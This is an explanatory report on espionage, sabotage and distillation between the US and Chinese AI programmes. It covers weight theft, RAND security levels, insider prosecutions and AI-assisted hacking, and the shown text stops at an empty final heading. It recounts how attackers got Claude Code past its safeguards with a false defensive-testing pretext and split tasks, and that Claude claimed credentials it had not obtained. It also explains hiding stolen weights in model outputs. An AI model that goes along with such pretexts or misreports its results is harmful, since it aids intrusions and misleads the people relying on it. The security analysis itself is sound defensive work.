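# Covert Sabotage and Espionage Between States Racing to Build Advanced AI

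## What states could steal or damage in a rival's AI programme

States competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can secretly copy a rival's research, plant hidden flaws in its systems, or slow its work down while denying any part in it. Most of the literature concerns the United States and China. *Two Loops* (2026), by researchers for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, describes a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades".

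### From chips to a finished model

Companies train large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on accelerators, specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training. These chips probably pass through Taiwan, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as central to AI chip production. A rival state could tamper with the chips on their way to the buyer. It could also count them, since the number of chips a company holds limits the size of the model it can train.

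The company mounts the chips in cabinets inside a datacentre. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point out that the newest AI cabinets use so much electricity and produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, which older datacentres may lack. An attacker can therefore stop the chips without touching them, by cutting off their power or cooling. The buildings are also vulnerable, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of datacentres with drones.

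Researchers and engineers write the training code and choose the methods. They publish some of what they know and keep the rest secret. These algorithmic secrets are methods that let a developer train a better model with the same chips, and a rival can obtain them by recruiting an employee or breaking into a network. Staff are also possible targets of violence. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over whether states would attack each other's AI projects, lists the assassination of leading researchers among the things an attacker might do.

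An AI company's code relies on software that other firms and volunteers maintain, so a flaw introduced into that software can reach the company in an ordinary update. A rival could also copy the very large body of text and other data that the company gathers, to save itself the work of collecting it, or slip corrupted material into it.

During the training run, which lasts weeks or months, the chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An interruption wastes chip time, and an unnoticed fault may produce a worse model. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without paying for the research or training. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

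Some developers publish their models' weights. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to use, according to Michael Froman, the interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A foreign intelligence service interested in Moonshot would look instead for its methods, its data and whatever it has not yet released.

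How much an attack on any of these parts hurts depends on what the victim is short of. Clancy and Naugle model AI growth as limited by one shortage after another. A country with plenty of accelerators grows until it runs out of electricity or water to run them, and each input takes a different time to expand. An adversary in their model looks for the input whose loss will hold the other side back most. A country with spare chips and a strained grid would suffer more from damage to a substation than from the loss of a chip shipment. Their model consists of diagrams of hypothesised causes without fitted numbers, so it helps explain how to choose a target but doesn't estimate the damage. They leave corrupted data and compromised chip supplies to later versions.

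### Espionage, sabotage and covert action

Espionage means secretly obtaining a rival's information without altering its systems. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, slowing or corrupting a rival's project. An operation is covert if the victim does not know who carried it out, or does not know that it happened, and overt if the attacker acts openly.

Sabotage can be overt or covert. A missile strike on a datacentre is overt. If a state hires criminals to cut the datacentre's cables, the damage is obvious but the state's involvement stays hidden. A subtle change to a training run might hide both, and the company would blame its disappointing model on bad luck or bad research.

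Intrusions into computer networks are harder to classify as espionage or sabotage, because the same break-in can serve several purposes. An intruder who reads a document about a company's training methods and then leaves has committed espionage, however valuable the document, since the company's own project continues as before.

An intruder who reads the same document might also leave a hidden way to return. This goes beyond espionage in the strict sense because it alters the system, but it falls short of sabotage because nothing has broken or slowed. The hidden access would work equally well for reading more documents or disrupting a training run later. A security team that finds it usually cannot tell which the intruder intended, and the intruder's own government may not have decided.

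Whether changing even a single file counts as sabotage depends on how the change affects the project. If an intruder alters the settings for a training run and this makes the model worse, that is sabotage, even if the change is small. But editing a log of visitors to the network only to hide the intrusion leaves the project unharmed, and is better understood as part of the spying.

Export controls are a borderline case under these definitions. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI, which resembles sabotage. But governments announce such rules openly, and the rules limit what sellers may supply rather than interfering with machines or files the rival already has.

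### Why states think a lead matters

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a large group of capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can do the work of a skilled workforce. A country with money and chips could then in effect buy workers, and national power would depend on how good a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

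Their military argument has two levels. At the lower level, nuclear deterrence stays intact, but a state gains weapons that let it subdue its adversaries, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", AI undermines nuclear deterrence itself, perhaps by revealing the locations of hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. The three suggest these possibilities but do not show that any of the weapons can be built.

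A lead of a few months could matter if AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. The country that gets there first may then speed up while its rival continues at the old pace. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a country that reached it six months early would make five years' worth of progress, at the old rate, before its rival started to accelerate. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

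This line of reasoning ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. Analysts dispute whether AI could confer one, and Delaney sets out the main objections. Even a very capable AI would find it hard to neutralise nuclear weapons, because a state can keep its command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite devastating retaliation. The lagging state might also keep up, because progress is gradual or because it keeps stealing the leader's weights, though a shortage of chips might leave it behind even with the same models. And a country able to overthrow its rival might prefer to trade with it and grow.

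Delaney's personal estimate is that there is about a 70 per cent chance that China's leaders would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. A government that believed this, rightly or wrongly, would have a motive to spy on the leading project and perhaps to slow it. Hendrycks and colleagues build on that motive in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. The same fear could also tempt a state into a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

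It is unclear whether the two countries are in a race in this sense. A race requires both sides to pursue roughly the same goal and to hurry for fear that the other will reach it first. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). He said they want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services, though China's military and security agencies have long pursued it too. Delaney likewise finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, the fear of losing a race to superintelligence is stronger in Washington than in Beijing, at least for now. That fear could grow quickly in Beijing if Chinese leaders came to think that American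 companies were close to superintelligence.

### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

Researchers usually measure China's lag in AI by how long ago American companies released a model as good as today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

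GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did somewhat better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, so a second estimate is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the model's lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) it tested in 2025.

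By contrast, test scores suggest that American and Chinese models are close. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's.

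Both kinds of figure can be accurate. When every strong model gets nearly full marks on a test, a model from six months ago looks almost as good as a new one. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, which no developer could have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of two recent Anthropic models. The harder, private test does not support that claim, and it is probably the better guide to the remaining gap.

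Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in July on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models. An early test by the American and British governments gave only an imprecise estimate of its cyber ability because, as CAISI acknowledged, the estimate rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

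By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, Sayem Ahmed reported that Artificial Analysis scored the leading American model at 65 and the leading Chinese one at 47, though a recent change in the firm's method had put Chinese models somewhat further behind. He also cited an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between two slightly older models, and suggested that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

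Most 2026 estimates that measure the gap in time put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so the gap between the laboratories could be wider or narrower, and a government that wants to know has a reason to spy. Which country is ahead also depends on the measure. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a comparison by Bloomberg Businessweek, describes China as leading on several indicators. When the magazine had seven models build the same shop website, the work cost $11.91 with China's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

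### Company targets and state attackers

Private companies own the leading US models. Delaney notes that these companies, rather than the government, make many of the key decisions about AI development, and that treating "the US" as a single player is a simplification. The leading Chinese developers are also companies, and Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026.

States may attack AI companies, which set their security budgets with competitors and criminals in mind and have to keep hiring quickly and shipping products. A foreign intelligence service can work on one target for years, place or recruit an employee, and accept costs that no criminal would. A company sees only its own network, while its government may know from other sources who is behind an intrusion. The company may also hesitate to report an intrusion that would alarm customers and investors.

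Private ownership also makes an attack harder to classify. A strike on a military base is an attack on the state that owns it, but when a company's datacentre is damaged, the victim's government has to decide whether to treat the damage as a crime, a commercial loss or an act of aggression. Delaney expects the US government to become much more involved if foreign attacks on AI companies begin. He also warns that an attacker could provoke a stronger reaction than it intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

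## Espionage by intruders and insiders

An intruder on an AI company's network or a spy on its staff can steal the weights of a finished model, the methods used to build it, or the company's plans. These differ in how much computing power a rival needs to use them and in how quickly they go out of date.

### What a thief gains

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they combine all the expensive parts of developing a model: the data, the research and the chip time. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), according to the estimate RAND used.

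That price is for modest use. Running a model for a few analysts takes few chips, but running enough copies to replace a large workforce takes many. A country short of chips that stole the leader's best model therefore couldn't use it on the leader's scale.

Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. At the average lag that Epoch AI found, a Chinese company that stole a leading model on its release day would have it about seven months before its own researchers could match it. Stealing an unreleased model would gain it more time. In either case, the advantage would start to shrink as soon as the victim trained a successor, and the thief would have to steal again. But the weights would reveal some of the techniques used to build the model, and the thief could train its own models on the stolen model's answers, as in distillation.

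*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. It reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year old would need about three times as much chip time to match a competitor with current ones, and about nine times as much if its methods were two years old.

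To get that saving, the thief has to train a model, which takes a large stock of chips, suitable data and engineers who understand what was stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that learned of it before publication would still have had to train its own language models, but could have made them much more usable. A secret can stay valuable for weeks or years, depending on how soon someone else discovers or publishes it.

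A government doesn't need chips to make use of a rival's plans. It might want to know when a company will start its next training run, how well an unreleased model performed, or whether the company's leaders think they are close to automating their own research. Public tests reveal little of this. The information may be out of date within weeks, when the company releases the model or changes its schedule, but it can affect large decisions in the meantime. A government can wait if it learns that its rival is less advanced than it feared, but it may hurry or start to consider sabotage if the rival is more advanced.

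### Copying a terabyte

The size of a model gives its owner some protection against theft, because a large file takes longer to copy. If a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each occupies one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

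A thief could finish over a weekend with the faster connection but would need 93 days with the slower one. That would give the company's security staff time to notice, and the model would lose much of its value in the meantime, since 93 days is over two-fifths of a seven-month lead. Some security specialists therefore want strict limits on the traffic leaving any machine that holds weights. Such a limit only has to slow the theft enough that someone catches the thief or the model goes out of date.

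Such limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. Ten megabytes of documents, enough for thousands of pages of plain text, would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, and an employee who remembers the main idea can pass it on without using the connection at all.

Limits on outgoing data are also hard to apply at a company that sells access to its model, because the machines that hold the weights have to send answers to customers all day. An intruder who controlled those machines could hide fragments of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, which is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this. A language model picks each word partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number, or seed. A separate, trusted computer can repeat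 the calculation with the same seed and check whether it gets the same words. Even honest answers can differ slightly from the repeated calculation because of rounding and hardware, so a thief can hide data only in differences that small.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if a service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model through its answers would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one. This estimate extrapolates from models much smaller than the leading ones and assumes that the intruder hasn't also reached the checking computer. A limit on each server doesn't help much if thousands of servers leak at once, so the total needs a limit too.

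The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about traffic limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The disagreement may be partly about where the limit is applied, since a company can restrict an internal research machine far more tightly than one that serves millions of customers.

### RAND's five security levels

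RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from password theft to armed break-in. They then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
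| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| 5 | The same services' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for routine espionage. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. Level 5 also requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except when they are in production use.

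RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and its interviewees disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some believed level-3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale summarizes expert opinion, and only real attacks would show how well it predicts whether an attack will succeed.

Companies rarely publish their own security level, so most assessments come from outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to intelligence services, but it offers no evidence for individual companies. An earlier essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gives lower estimates. It puts OpenAI slightly above level 2, as a guess, and describes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached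 level 2 as credible.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover attacks that a state designs specifically for Anthropic. The company expects to need stronger protection later, particularly if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

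Some developers may not meet even level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March the company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Nobody obtained a model's weights in either incident. *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's level 2 forbids.

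The same essay notes that Anthropic has begun limiting outgoing traffic. Anthropic sets these limits through its network, while at level 4 RAND calls for limits built into hardware, which an intruder who controls the software can't simply switch off.

### Insiders in court

An insider can avoid much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who consistently named human sources as the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. A foreign service might recruit or plant an employee, or learn secrets from a researcher who talks too freely at a conference. The specialists pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

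The best-documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024 and expanded the indictment in February 2025 to cover seven categories of trade secrets, according to NE Herald's *US: Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets*. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to thousands of pages of confidential material.

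The Justice Department announced the verdict before sentencing. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each count of economic espionage and up to 10 for each count of theft.

Accounts of the case differ on whom Ding was working for. Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) that he took the documents, which concerned AI chip technology, to build a start-up in China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the theft in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) as carried out "on behalf of the Chinese government."

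To prove economic espionage under US law, prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They don't have to show that the government recruited, paid or instructed him. The verdict is consistent with a defendant who hoped to get rich from a start-up and expected his country's government to benefit too, and it doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence ran him as an agent.

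In a later case that involves no state, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in a federal court in California in August 2025. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files about its Grok model before moving to OpenAI, another American company. Engineers often carry knowledge with them when they change employers, and a court has to distinguish experience from theft. These moves also give a foreign intelligence service good cover, since an employee it has recruited may copy the same files as one acting out of ambition.

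### Intrusions blamed on states

There is no public proof that a state has stolen a leading developer's model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that one or perhaps two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, but it was referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral that leaked after the developers had shared them with outsiders. Neither leak involved a known intrusion.

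In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology from conversations between staff. Such conversations can contain algorithmic secrets. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

In September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group warned that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. According to CNN, the group said the hackers had a range of motives, including espionage and extortion. As CNN describes it, the warning includes no example of a state stealing a leading model. Google sells security services, which gives it a commercial interest in such warnings, but it also sees much hostile activity first-hand.

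Evidence of Chinese state hacking against other American targets is stronger. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Justice Department operation in August 2026 against the scanning and relay systems of a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in September 2024 it broke into Department of Energy laboratories. American prosecutors made these claims on the record and seized domains, so the account is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing. Lee names no AI company among the targets.

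China makes similar accusations. In December 2024 its national computer emergency response centre accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets by breaking into a Chinese institute that designs advanced materials and a Chinese smart energy and digital information company. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long campaign against the centre in Xi'an that keeps China's official time. Chinese officials published a list of tools and dates, but not enough of the underlying evidence for outsiders to confirm who was responsible.

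Leaked documents support the general charge that the United States hacks Chinese technology companies. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014 that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, citing files taken by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to a leaked figure cited by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. As with the Chinese operations, no public evidence shows that American agencies have stolen from a Chinese AI developer.

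The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance. RAND notes that most of the skilled, persistent groups behind state intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks they knew of had never become public. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group of more than 20 specialists and officials ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage of AI assets as the field's top priority. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security.

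### AI as the intruder's assistant

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the activities of a group that the company called GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They got past the model's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

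Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also reported that Claude had made things up, for example claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Some independent security researchers doubted that attackers had got such autonomous work out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Others complained that Anthropic had published no evidence for blaming China and none of the technical traces that defenders use to search their own networks for the same intruders.

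These doubts affect some parts of the account more than others. Anthropic runs the service the hackers used and could see their instructions and what Claude did in response, so it was well placed to know that someone had used the model to break into networks. It had less direct evidence of who they were, and outsiders can't check its reasoning. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent depends on how the work is counted, since a person may need only minutes to choose the targets and decide what to steal, and those decisions may still determine the result.

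Lee describes a comparable attack over four days in early July 2026, in which a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry later confirmed that AI agents had broken into government agencies but did not say who was behind them. The Israeli security firm Dream, which discovered the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. If attackers run a freely downloadable model, no company like Anthropic is monitoring its use.

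Tests by AISI, the British government institute, give a more controlled measure of what AI adds. In 2026 AISI built a simulated corporate network and had models attempt a 32-step attack on it. Given the same amount of computing power per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how it would fare against a well-guarded AI company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's performance on benchmark tasks is now doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight previously.

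RAND's levels are based on estimates of the people, time and money an attack takes. If AI agents do the work of some of those people, a group with a level-3 budget could attempt attacks that used to require an intelligence service, and a company could become less safe without changing anything. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. It is not clear whether attackers or defenders gain more, though an intruder may need only one of the many flaws in a large company's old software.

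### How much time theft saves

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-studied case of a state using espionage to catch up in a strategic technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, had separately offered the Soviets information. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

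In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved one to two years, and thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen design. Both estimates are only informed judgements about what would have happened without the spying, but they are close to each other.

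The saving was limited because the Soviet Union needed more than the design in Fuchs's documents. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, distrusted both his scientists and his spies, so the scientists had to repeat much of the work to confirm it. They were also capable of designing a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

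Espionage may have mattered more at the start, when it revealed what others were planning. A secret British study that concluded an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in 1941, and reports like it helped persuade Soviet leaders to begin a programme in the middle of a war. A government that learns today that its rival expects to automate AI research might react similarly, even if it learns nothing about the methods.

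Like the bomb design, stolen algorithmic secrets show a country what works and spare it some failed experiments. But a country without enough chips will still be delayed, as one without enough uranium was then. The theft probably saves less time than it did for the bomb, because AI researchers publish more, change jobs more often and rediscover each other's ideas.

Stealing model weights has no real counterpart in the atomic espionage of the 1940s, because nobody could copy a finished bomb electronically. A state that stole a rival's weights could close the whole gap between them at once. But that gap is only a matter of months, and the thief would match only the stolen model while the victim kept working on the next one.

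Stealing a model is more valuable if the model can do most of the work of designing its successor. A thief with enough chips could then use it to speed up its own AI research instead of waiting for another chance to steal. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for protection against top-priority state operations, focuses mainly on a laboratory close to fully automating AI research.

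## Copying a rival's model through its own service

A company that sells access to its model has to show customers the model's answers, so a competitor can pose as a customer, collect the answers, and train its own model on them. This kind of training is called distillation, and it requires no break-in or recruited employee. In 2026 American officials began to treat it as a national security problem, while the Chinese government called it ordinary business.

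### From query to training example

A developer picks a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, and gathers thousands of questions that require it. A program sends the questions to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and pairs each good one with its question. Training software then adjusts the weights of the weaker model, known as the student, so that it gets better at predicting the teacher's answers word by word. With enough examples, the student can often solve similar problems that were not in its training data.

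In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which Khaleej Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of chips because they can use one expensive query many times.

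Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful than final answers alone, because the student can learn the method as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests from DeepSeek that asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever earned a high grade. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude this way too.

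### What the student learns

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model. Distillation passes on only the skills that the copier's questions draw out and can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and the copier still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from. But the copy can be much smaller than the original, so it takes less computing power to run. For a country short of chips, a small model with a few of the leader's skills may be more useful than a stolen one too large for it to run widely.

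Distillation also lets a copier keep up with new models, whereas stolen weights go out of date. A copier with working accounts can switch to the teacher's successor as soon as it goes on sale. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But the copier still depends on the teacher, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

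Sources differ on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

Better defences against distillation provide a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. In July, Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubted that the United States could stop distillation. By November the defences seemed to be having some effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but delayed it, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese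 AI model development* (2026). The claim rests on one anonymous source, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The delay suggests that distillation mattered to Z.ai, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress mostly depends on it.

### The American accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

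Anthropic made larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese developers that Anthropic named, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in the later report |
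|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and passed off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. If so, Moonshot exposed its customers to an American company while trying to copy that company's model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes one request that apparently gave Anthropic a glimpse of Chinese military surveillance. A user whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to China's army had asked Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was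 behaving abnormally.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* gives the fullest account of the advisory. The companies allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide the country they come from. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

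The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they believed Beijing had tacitly encouraged the practice but hadn't directed it.

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its own servers, so its traffic figures deserve more confidence than its identification of the customers. It based the February identifications on internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these identifications. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, as Just Security notes, but like Anthropic, it competes with the companies it accuses. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Chinese researchers openly training models on answers from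 American models, which is independent evidence of the practice but not of the fraudulent accounts.

The evidence that Beijing knew is stronger for recent months than for 2024. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, so the government had heard the complaint by then. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in general, particularly to put cheap models into factories, but they contain no instruction to copy American models.

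### China's reply

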